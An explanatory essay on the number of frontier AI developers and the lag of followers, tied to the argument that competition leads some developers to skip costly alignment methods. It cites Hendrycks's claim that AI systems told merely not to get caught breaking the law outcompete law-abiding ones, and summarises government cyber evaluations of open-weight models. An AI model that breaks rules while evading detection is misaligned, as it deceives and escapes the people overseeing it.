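# How many developers are at the AI frontier, and how fast their capabilities spread

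## Why does the number of AI developers matter for alignment?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research concerned with getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Alignment researchers have to find techniques that work and get the developers of the strongest systems to use them. Most of these developers are companies that compete for customers, investors and staff, so each has a reason to leave out a technique that would slow it down. How hard it is to get them to use such a technique depends partly on how many of them there are and how soon others can match them.

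Some alignment researchers conclude from this that a technique that makes AI systems weaker or more expensive is no solution, because some developer among many will skip it and outcompete those who use it. This affects which projects they think are worth doing. Christiano's *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017) set three requirements for alignment techniques. They should be secure (they hold up against an adversary), competitive (they add little expense) and scalable (they keep working as AI improves). Christiano thought most research programmes were very unlikely to meet them. If the developers who matter are few, and the rest are far behind, researchers who apply the competitiveness requirement strictly may be rejecting methods that would work.

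### What alignment costs

An alignment method is any step in training, testing or running an AI system that makes the system more likely to do what people intend. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried one on a language model, a program that continues whatever text its user supplies. Redwood wanted the model to write adventure stories in which nobody gets hurt. The blog post *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* gives an example in which a villain fires his gun, and the retrained model should continue with a lucky dodge, a magic shield or an empty gun. A model could easily pass this test by writing that nothing happened or that it was all a dream, but those stories would be bad. Part of the experiment was therefore to find out how much the training would worsen the writing.

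A company that sells a story-writing program would face the same trade-off. Making the program safe might make its stories duller, require the company to hire people to label thousands of violent passages, or delay the launch by two months. Alignment cost includes the lost capability, the money and the time. Much of the literature calls it the alignment tax.

Christiano calls a method competitive when it imposes minimal overhead, performance penalties or restrictions compared with the best AI that anyone could build by any means. He points out that avoiding unsafe AI is easy because one can always build a spreadsheet instead, so the only question is how much one has to sacrifice. Restrictions count as sacrifices because a method that forbids some training technique might lose nothing this year but a great deal once that technique turns out to be important. Nobody can tell in advance how large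 that loss will be.

He would also accept a method that uses some resources, as long as its share of the developer's total shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. For example, a developer might devote 10 units out of 100 to alignment today, 20 out of 1,000 on the next system and 30 out of 10,000 on the one after that. He would accept this because the share falls from 10% to 0.3%, even though the amount triples.

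*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead can use a method without losing that lead, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. One of the proposals trains a model to imitate a person who can consult that same model for help. Hubinger expected this to be competitive for general decision-making but not for fine motor control, so its training competitiveness depends on which of those the economy mostly wants. It would not be performance competitive if hard problems need flashes of insight that a large tree of people consulting one another cannot reproduce. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but renames training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness".

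In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) offered one guess at how much longer it takes to build an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). He reasoned that an aligned system needs extra code and testing, and that its builders cannot always take the fastest route. His page on Arbital, a website where readers could vote on such propositions, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He proposed that the careful project typically takes at least 50% longer, or two years longer. This is a judgement about hypothetical projects and nobody has measured it, but the extra time can be compared with how far behind a competitor is.

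### The selection argument

Put in steps, the argument that costly methods lose out runs like this:

1. An alignment method has a significant cost in capability, time or money.
2. Many developers can build systems of comparable capability.
3. At least one of them skips the method.
4. Users, money and influence flow to that developer, because its systems are better, cheaper or earlier.
5. So the method does not make the world safe, even if it works on every system whose developer applies it.

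Step 3 depends heavily on step 2, the premise that there are many developers. If each developer independently adopts the method with probability 0.9, all of them adopt it about 73% of the time when there are three developers, but only about 12% of the time when there are twenty. Real developers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, and formal models of AI races account for this. Even so, the outcome depends more on the least careful developer as the number of developers grows.

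Christiano argues that no developer can adopt an uncompetitive method alone, because by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from someone who would welcome unaligned AI. Likewise, he argues, a country that handicaps its AI industry for safety risks losing its place to a less prudent one. Regulation could prevent this, but he thinks it would be hard to enforce within one country and harder between several. His conclusion is still milder than step 5. He expects society to accept some loss of efficiency for alignment, with each further loss making the necessary coordination harder. On that view, getting twenty developers to adopt a method that loses little efficiency might be about as hard as getting three to adopt one that loses a lot.

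*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection will favour less scrupulous AI systems. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection occurs when individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new systems out of old ones, and customers adopt some systems more than others, so Hendrycks expects selection to act on AI too. A business system told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that one told never to break the law can, plus a few things the other can't, so it does better when those things are profitable. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic AI, others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023)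 restates the argument, drawing heavily on his paper.

Hendrycks's historical example is weaker than his logic. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, ran on explicit rules that a person could inspect. Later deep learning systems learn from data and are much harder to understand, and Hendrycks interprets this change as competition eroding safety. The example shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show a developer dropping an available safety method and beating a rival who kept it, as step 4 requires.

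Step 4 has another weakness. Customers often want a system that does what they intended, so some alignment work improves the product and has a negative cost. Hendrycks grants that there are economic incentives for safety but thinks the appetite for performance outweighs them. That is an empirical claim that could be true of some methods and false of others. He also allows that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop selection from operating, so step 3 can fail if everybody agrees. The essay *Alignment is not all you need* raises a concern in the other direction, that pressure to be first might keep a developer from properly implementing a working solution it fully meant to use.

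### "Many developers" can mean two things

The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. The many-developers premise can be read in two ways. On the crowded-frontier reading, many developers are at the frontier at the same time. On the quick-follower reading, many developers will reach today's frontier level soon after the leaders do, however few leaders there are. The quick-follower reading is measured by the lag, which is the number of months between the first model to reach a capability level and a follower's first model to reach it.

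Hendrycks does not separate the number of developers from the number of AI systems. He describes a hopeful scenario in which a single well-meaning laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a reasonable price, so that others have little reason to build their own. He finds this highly improbable because he expects many useful AI systems to improve gradually side by side, rather than one to leap ahead overnight. But one developer can supply thousands of systems, each adapted to a different customer. In his account, some of the variation among systems arises when less responsible companies give their copies weaker constraints. That kind of selection would continue even with few developers, except where the developer builds in limits that customers can't remove. He also remarks that companies with less capable designs will copy more capable ones, which fits the view that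 other developers quickly follow the leader.

Suppose that only two developers are at the frontier and both use the costly method. The crowded-frontier reading is then false, and step 3 fails for now because neither developer has skipped the method. But if fifteen other developers reach the same level six months later, some of them will probably skip it, and the world has six months before their systems arrive. Counting the developers at the frontier doesn't show whether the lag is six months or six years, so someone has to measure the lag as well.

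Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness already accounts for the lead, since he asks what a team *with a lead* can do without falling behind. Let L be the lead in months and c the delay that the method causes, counting any loss of capability as the number of months it sets the developer back. The developer stays ahead as long as c is smaller than L. If a careful project takes 50% longer, as Yudkowsky guesses, then one that a careless team could finish in 24 months takes a careful team 36, so the careful team needs a lead of more than a year. A method that adds three weeks needs a lead of only slightly more than three weeks.

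That treats the delay as happening only once. If the method lengthens every round of development, the lead keeps shrinking. If each round takes 10% longer, the leader loses one month in every eleven, so a six-month lead lasts 66 months against followers who keep up their full pace. With a 50% increase, it lasts 18 months. Christiano's demand that the method take a shrinking share of resources matters here, because the lead shrinks more slowly as the added time falls towards zero. These figures apply only to followers who advance independently. Those who progress by copying the leader, for example through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), slow down when the leader does.

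Under the quick-follower reading, customers have a reason to leave a careful leader only once its alignment method sets it back by more than the follower's lag. Until then, a follower that skips the method still has the worse product. But if some fixed level of capability is enough to do great harm, a careless follower is dangerous as soon as it reaches that level, whatever its market share and however far ahead the leaders are. This is not strictly the selection argument, since no developer displaces another, but it rests on the same lag. How much the lag helps depends on how the leaders use it. Hubinger mentions using a safe and powerful system to help with further alignment research, or to gain an advantage decisive enough to reduce the risk from everyone else.

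### The terms of measurement

Counting the developers at the frontier requires a way to rank their models. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If the questions are public, a model's training data may contain them and their answers, in which case its score overstates its ability. The makers of held-out benchmarks keep the questions private to prevent this.

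Two developers almost never tie exactly, so any count of frontier developers depends on a rule for how close to the top a developer's best model must be. The rule might set a maximum number of points below the best score or a maximum number of months behind the best model. A looser rule gives a longer list. A count means little without its rule, because two people using different rules can correctly report three frontier developers or eight from the same scores.

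A follower's lag is the time between the first model to reach some benchmark score and the follower's own first model to reach it. If the first appears in January and the second in July, the lag is six months. That figure applies only to that score on that benchmark, and the same follower may trail by three months in programming and by a year in mathematics. By July the leader has usually improved, so a follower with a steady lag keeps pace without catching up.

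Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and the totals are written as powers of ten (10^25 is a one with 25 zeros after it). Computing hardware costs money and takes time to obtain, so the compute used to train the best models roughly limits how many developers can try to match them.

The last distinction is between open-weight and closed models. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. If the developer publishes them, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it and train it further. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, or not at all. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls these models "closed-weight". A model that a company keeps for its own staff is also closed,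 and outsiders who rank only the models they can test will miss it. Publishing the weights also changes who makes the choice in step 3, because anyone able to retrain the model can then try to undo whatever alignment method its developer applied.

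## How many developers are at the frontier?

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, keeps a database of companies near the frontier but says it has no formal criteria for choosing them. It prioritizes companies whose models are close to the best in general ability, along with a few that are commercially important. Its page *Leading AI companies* refers to "a handful" of companies and laboratories, and it would be hard to be much more exact without a rule for which ones to count.

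One rule includes every developer that has held the top score on a general index of capability. A looser rule includes those whose best model is no more than a few months behind the top. A third, which regulators tend to prefer, includes everyone who has trained a model with more than a set amount of compute. For December 2026, the first rule gives two developers, the second at least three, and the third at least thirteen.

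The first two rules need an index, usually the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch fixes the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so it takes a little under four weeks to rise by one point.

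How far a developer trails is the time since a rival first matched the score of the developer's best model. This gap equals the lag on the day the developer releases that model, then grows by a month every month until the developer releases a better one.

| Date | Held the top ECI score that year | Trails by three months or less | Trails by six months or less | Has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP |
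|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1 (OpenAI) | 1 (OpenAI) | 1 (OpenAI) | 3 |
| End of 2024 | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 1 (OpenAI) | 6 (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft, xAI) | 11 |
| End of 2025 | 2 (OpenAI, Google) | 2 (OpenAI, Google) | 3 (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic) | at least 13 |
| August 2026 | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 5 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot, Alibaba) | at least 13 |
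| December 2026 | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 3 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) | at least 3 | at least 13 |

The ECI columns through August 2026 are calculated from Epoch's scores for individual models as of 1 September 2026. The December row relies on the few scores Epoch announced during the autumn. All the counts exclude models that developers have kept internal.

### The record-holders

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the top ECI score since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The Decoder's report *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* lists 17 changes of lead since then, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

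That count overstates how often the lead changed hands, because it includes companies replacing their own models. In Epoch's September data, too, 17 models set a new record after GPT-4, the last of them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but eight of the 17 were OpenAI models that replaced another OpenAI model. The lead passed from one company to another only nine times, and OpenAI held it for about 86% of the days between the release of GPT-4 and that of Fable 5. Google held it twice in that period, for 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days at the end of that year.

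Who holds the record can also depend on when Epoch AI computes the index. Epoch fits the scores of all models together, so new results can shift the score of an old model whose own data have not changed. Epoch has also changed its statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. In Epoch's figures from about May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, which would have made it the record-holder for two weeks that February and March. By September its score had fallen to 154.6, below the 156.2 of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and Google no longer had any records in 2026.

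Claude Fable 5 similarly moved from slightly behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the June figures to slightly ahead in the September ones. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5, 159.3 to 165.8, includes GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, so we can't be sure which model was better.

The list of three companies is more stable than their order. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to joining it in July 2025, when its Grok 4 model scored 146.9 and the record was 147.5.

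### Three months behind, or six

For the selection argument, the relevant group is every developer that trails the leader by less than the delay an alignment method would cause. Counting only the record-holders is too narrow, because a company two weeks behind the leader is still a rival. The three-month and six-month rules correspond to methods that would cause delays of about three and six months.

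Meta's return in 2026 shows how the calculation works. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, and it scored 155.1 in the May figures. No model had scored that high by the end of 2025, when the best was GPT-5.2 Pro at 154.2. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, scored 155.3. Muse Spark came out 62 days later, a lag of two months, so Meta counted as a frontier developer under the three-month rule.

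It didn't stay one for long, because Epoch revised its figures. In the June edition, Muse Spark slipped to 154.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released on 11 December, rose to 154.7. That made Muse Spark's lag nearly four months. In the September edition it scored 152.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025, and the lag grew to more than four and a half months. A revision of two and a half points, within Epoch's margin of error, more than doubled the lag. In all three editions, Meta passes a six-month test on Muse Spark's release day.

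These swings happen because the top score rises in jumps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), and the top score went from 130 to 136.6 in a day. By the end of that year five other developers had models scoring between those two numbers, so all five trailed by 3.6 months. The count for the end of 2024 is therefore one developer with a three-month tolerance and six with a four-month tolerance. One of the six is Microsoft, because of Phi-4, a small model that few people would have considered a frontier model.

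The three-month cutoff is even more arbitrary at the end of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97, just short of the 150 that GPT-5 had scored in August, so Anthropic trailed by almost five months and fails the test. If Opus 4.5 had scored 0.04 points more, the first rival model to reach its score would have been GPT-5 Pro in October, and Anthropic would have passed.

In August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic were within three months of the frontier. Google and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba trailed by 5.3 months. xAI, Meta and China's DeepSeek trailed by 6.2 months, missing the six-month cutoff by about a week. Counting by points avoids the sudden jumps in a count by months, but it also has a cutoff that developers can narrowly miss. Seven points is about half a year of progress, and six developers were within seven points of Fable 5. Meta and DeepSeek missed that cutoff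 by about 0.3 points. Any sensible rule for "within six months" would therefore have counted between five and eight developers that summer, rather than two.

### Counting by training compute

Defining the frontier by training compute avoids arguments about benchmarks, and governments like this measure because developers can know the figure before they release a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, to train GPT-4.

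In June 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold, from twelve developers. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. xAI, Meta, Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) had two each, and NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. Going by announcement dates, three developers had passed the threshold by the end of 2023 and eleven by the end of 2024. Alibaba probably became the thirteenth in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, though Epoch marks that estimate as speculative.

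Few people think Aramco is at the frontier. It is on the list because the threshold is fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch estimates that they grow about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold that matches the frontier today will be about ten times too low in eighteen months. The count also can't fall. Inflection is still on the list, although Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024. So is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch listed it.

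A fixed threshold can also leave out developers who belong near the top. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored just under 150 on the ECI, about the same as GPT-5. Epoch estimates that its training took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than Inflection used for Inflection-2 in 2023. DeepSeek had learned to get far more capability from the same number of operations, so one of the strongest Chinese developers might not count under this rule.

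Many of the compute figures are also rough estimates. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute Epoch knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the threshold. Epoch believed another 22 models were below the threshold but couldn't be sure.

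Forecasts of the number of models use the same thresholds. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how much compute will be available for AI and assumes it will be divided among models of different sizes as it was from 2017 to 2023. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Taken alone, these numbers seem to confirm the premise that there are many developers at the frontier.

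In contrast, the same paper forecasts that the yearly count will stay roughly flat if the threshold moves with the largest model of the day. Its median forecasts, which have wide uncertainty, are about seven models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest model's compute (at least a third of it) and about 15 within a full order of magnitude. A leading developer may train several models in a year, so seven models probably means fewer than seven developers.

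Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and the length of runs, then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below it much as it has been since 2010. In the median scenario, about 30 notable models are trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. But only 11 models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

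In Epoch's other scenarios, that last number ranges from 3 to 56. The low estimate assumes that investment stalls and only one or two developers keep paying for the biggest runs. The high estimate assumes that investors expect trillions in revenue and spread their money widely. This range is the forecast figure most relevant to the selection argument, but it is too wide to settle much.

For its database, Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released. This definition keeps up with growth in compute, but it fixes the size of the frontier in advance, because the top five always contains five models, whether they come from five companies or two.

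### Who has joined and who has dropped out

Meta's distance from the frontier has changed the most. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1-405B reached a level that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached only a month earlier. When Llama 4 came out in April 2025, the best of its released models scored 133 against a record of 144.6, a lag of nearly seven months. Meta then had no new model on the index for a year, and just before Muse Spark's release it trailed by almost nineteen months. Two updates that summer raised its score to 155.2, about six months behind. A company with enough money can evidently fall far behind and recover most of the lost ground, so a count of developers at the frontier on one date understates how many could be there a year later.

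xAI went from nothing to within three months of the leaders in about two years, then lost ground. Grok 4 had a lag of 2.8 months in July 2025 and Grok 4.20 one of three months in February 2026. Grok 4.5 trailed by nearly seven months when it came out in July 2026.

Mistral, the French company Europeans most often describe as their answer to OpenAI, has fallen steadily further behind the frontier. It was three and a half months behind with Mistral Large 2 in July 2024 and almost eight months behind with Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, matched the level o1 had reached sixteen months earlier.

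Two Chinese developers have passed the three-month test at release. Alibaba passed by one day in September 2024, when its Qwen2.5-72B matched a level that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached in June. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, about a month after o1 had passed that level, and for a few weeks DeepSeek was closer to OpenAI than Google or Anthropic was. The gap was only a month largely because o1's jump was so big. In its own comparison of American and Chinese models, Epoch AI found that the smallest gap since 2023 was four months and that every model at the frontier in that time was American. By August 2026 DeepSeek trailed by six months, and Moonshot and Alibaba had overtaken it.

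Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the most alarm of any Chinese release in 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. On the broader ECI it scored 157.3, five points below Fable 5, and lagged by 4.4 months. That gap is small enough to matter for the selection argument, but beating the leaders at front-end coding doesn't put Moonshot level with them overall. Epoch's September data also omit models from ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, so the Chinese count may be too low.

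Well-funded start-ups have made less difference than their budgets suggest. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first models in July 2026, and the better one was about nine months behind the frontier. An automated forecast by FutureSearch in October put the company's models at 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, where the top five models scored 54 to 58. Safe Superintelligence had released nothing, and neither had Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, or AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion. FutureSearch's pages are machine-written and its arrival dates for these companies are guesses, but the lack of releases is easy to verify.

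The companies at the very top have hardly changed, while the group just behind them keeps changing. No company outside the original three has held the ECI record. Six others have come within about three months of it since the start of 2024 (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral, Microsoft, and Alibaba with a couple of its models), but none was that close in August 2026.

### October to December 2026

Google returned to the frontier in the autumn, but OpenAI and Anthropic had the leading models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record score of 166 in September, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164. Which of the two companies leads therefore depends on whether a customer needs math or programming.

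By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a score of 166, level with Fable 5.1 after a revision. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February. No model released by mid-August had scored above 162.5, so Google was at most about ten weeks behind and passed the three-month test again.

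Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a summary of the companies' own announcements. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that this was higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted. Fable 5.2 also scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, taking first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

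An eight-point jump is more than half a year of ordinary progress, so a count by points would have dropped Google from the frontier immediately. A count by months kept it there, because the other companies had been level with Anthropic until a few days before. Which count is right depends on whether Anthropic's rivals can match the jump quickly. In *AI #197*, an early December issue of a widely read weekly newsletter, thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but complained that it had become less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things.

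The six-month group is harder to determine for December. To qualify, a developer needed to score above 161.7, the score GPT-5.5 Pro set in April. In August, only OpenAI and Anthropic had come within four points of that, but Google has since passed it. Meta's newest model in November was Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive tasks. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, which would have to beat Alibaba's August model by more than five points to qualify.

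## How far behind are the best open-weight and Chinese models?

Only three companies have led the frontier since 2023, so the premise that many developers are at the frontier now depends on how quickly the others follow. Most estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the closed models they match.

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese, so open-weight models and Chinese models trail the frontier by nearly the same amount. Leaving out the non-Chinese open-weight models hardly changes the results since July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 was the best of them. Before that, Chinese developers trailed by noticeably more. The main exception is Alibaba, which sells access to its strongest Qwen models without publishing their weights.

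### How to compute a lag

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI in Epoch's May figures. The first model to pass that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by 153 days, or about five months.

That figure is less precise than it looks. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the bottom of that range more than eight months before Kimi K2.6 came out, and no model had yet reached the top. Errors in the index tend to shift the scores of neighbouring models in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is smaller than this, but it still amounts to months.

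Epoch AI deals with this by averaging over many days and allowing for error. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model to date and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, Epoch recomputed the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark results. It treated the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of those runs. By this rule, the average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points.

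The 5% rule favors the follower in uncertain cases. If the open model must simply have the higher score, Epoch's average lag rises to six months. Six is probably the better figure for the selection argument, because the leaders take almost seven months to gain 8 points at their recent pace of 14 points a year. The six-month average is also longer than Kimi K2.6's five months because a lag keeps growing between releases, and by 28 May Kimi K2.6 was more than six months behind.

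Scores also rise in jumps, so a follower's score usually lands between those of two of the leaders' models. The usual rule measures the lag from the next model up, which gives a shorter lag than measuring from the model just below. Fitting a smooth line through the leaders' scores gives a third estimate. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) tried all three methods on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months before Kimi K3, and GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months before it. The smooth line gave a lag of 6.1 months. Epoch later gave Kimi K3 a higher score, but the model was still 4.4 months behind.

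### Looking backward and looking forward

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. Someone worried about careless followers would rather know how long the followers will take to reach today's frontier. The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed.

Suppose the gap is *G* points, the leaders gain *a* points a year and the followers gain *b*. The backward-looking lag is *G/a* years and the forward-looking lag is *G/b* years. If the gap is 8 points and the leaders gain 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is about seven months. If the followers gain 10 points a year, they will need almost ten months to reach the leaders' current level.

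The forward-looking lag can only be forecast. scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 with restricted access, as the target and estimated its ECI score at 161. If Moonshot's trend continued, the company would reach that score in late December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months. Z.ai's trend gave 8.8 months, and the trend for the best Chinese models as a group gave 11. Even if the trends hold, the uncertainty is large, with the 90% intervals for the two companies running from 6.6 to 12.5 months. But every central estimate is well above the backward-looking lag of the same week.

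A backward-looking lag also doesn't change when a leader makes a big jump. If a company released a model 20 points better than anything before it, the followers would still match the same earlier models, so the release wouldn't change their lags. But the gap in points and the forward-looking lag would both grow immediately.

### General capability

The US government estimates a longer lag than Epoch does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

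CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and gave each area equal weight. The two held-out benchmarks were the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a working program in a different programming language.

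CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a technique from exam design. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so the ratio between two models' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) is the same for every task.

On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week, scored 1260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving any given task (3^2.3 ≈ 12). If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. CAISI's later reports describe the scale as a tenfold increase in odds per 400 points, which makes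 the same gap about 14-fold because of rounding.

Most of the gap came from a few tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% or more on three mathematics contests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much further behind on three other tests, including the two held-out ones. It scored 46% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles against GPT-5.5's 79%, 44% on PortBench against 78%, and 32% on a set of hacking challenges against 71%.

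Much of the difference between CAISI's eight-month lag and Kimi K2.6's five-month lag comes from the choice of model rather than the method. The ECI uses different tests and statistics from CAISI's, but it also puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, so by the simple rule the model's lag on the ECI was also more than eight months. Kimi K2.6 came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored nearly two points higher. Because the frontier moved little between August and November 2025, that higher score shortened the lag by more than three months.

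Z.ai released the next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. That puts it about six months behind, compared with about eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the tests, since CAISI's July results don't include ARC-AGI-2. On PortBench, a held-out programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro's 44% and far below GPT-5.5's 78% and Claude Mythos Preview's 80%.

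The lag is similar on more unusual tests. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject, includes a benchmark of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on this benchmark rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months in September 2026.

### Cyber

Cyber capability gets the most attention because a capable open-weight model could cause harm immediately, and an attacker doesn't need the best model if an older one is good enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag as time for defenders to fix their systems using the best closed models, before attackers have an equally strong model without the safeguards.

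*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, finds a lag of four to seven months. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

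AISI also tested longer attacks on simulated company networks. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even at release. AISI trusts these results less because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it lacks the hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the step count doesn't show which.

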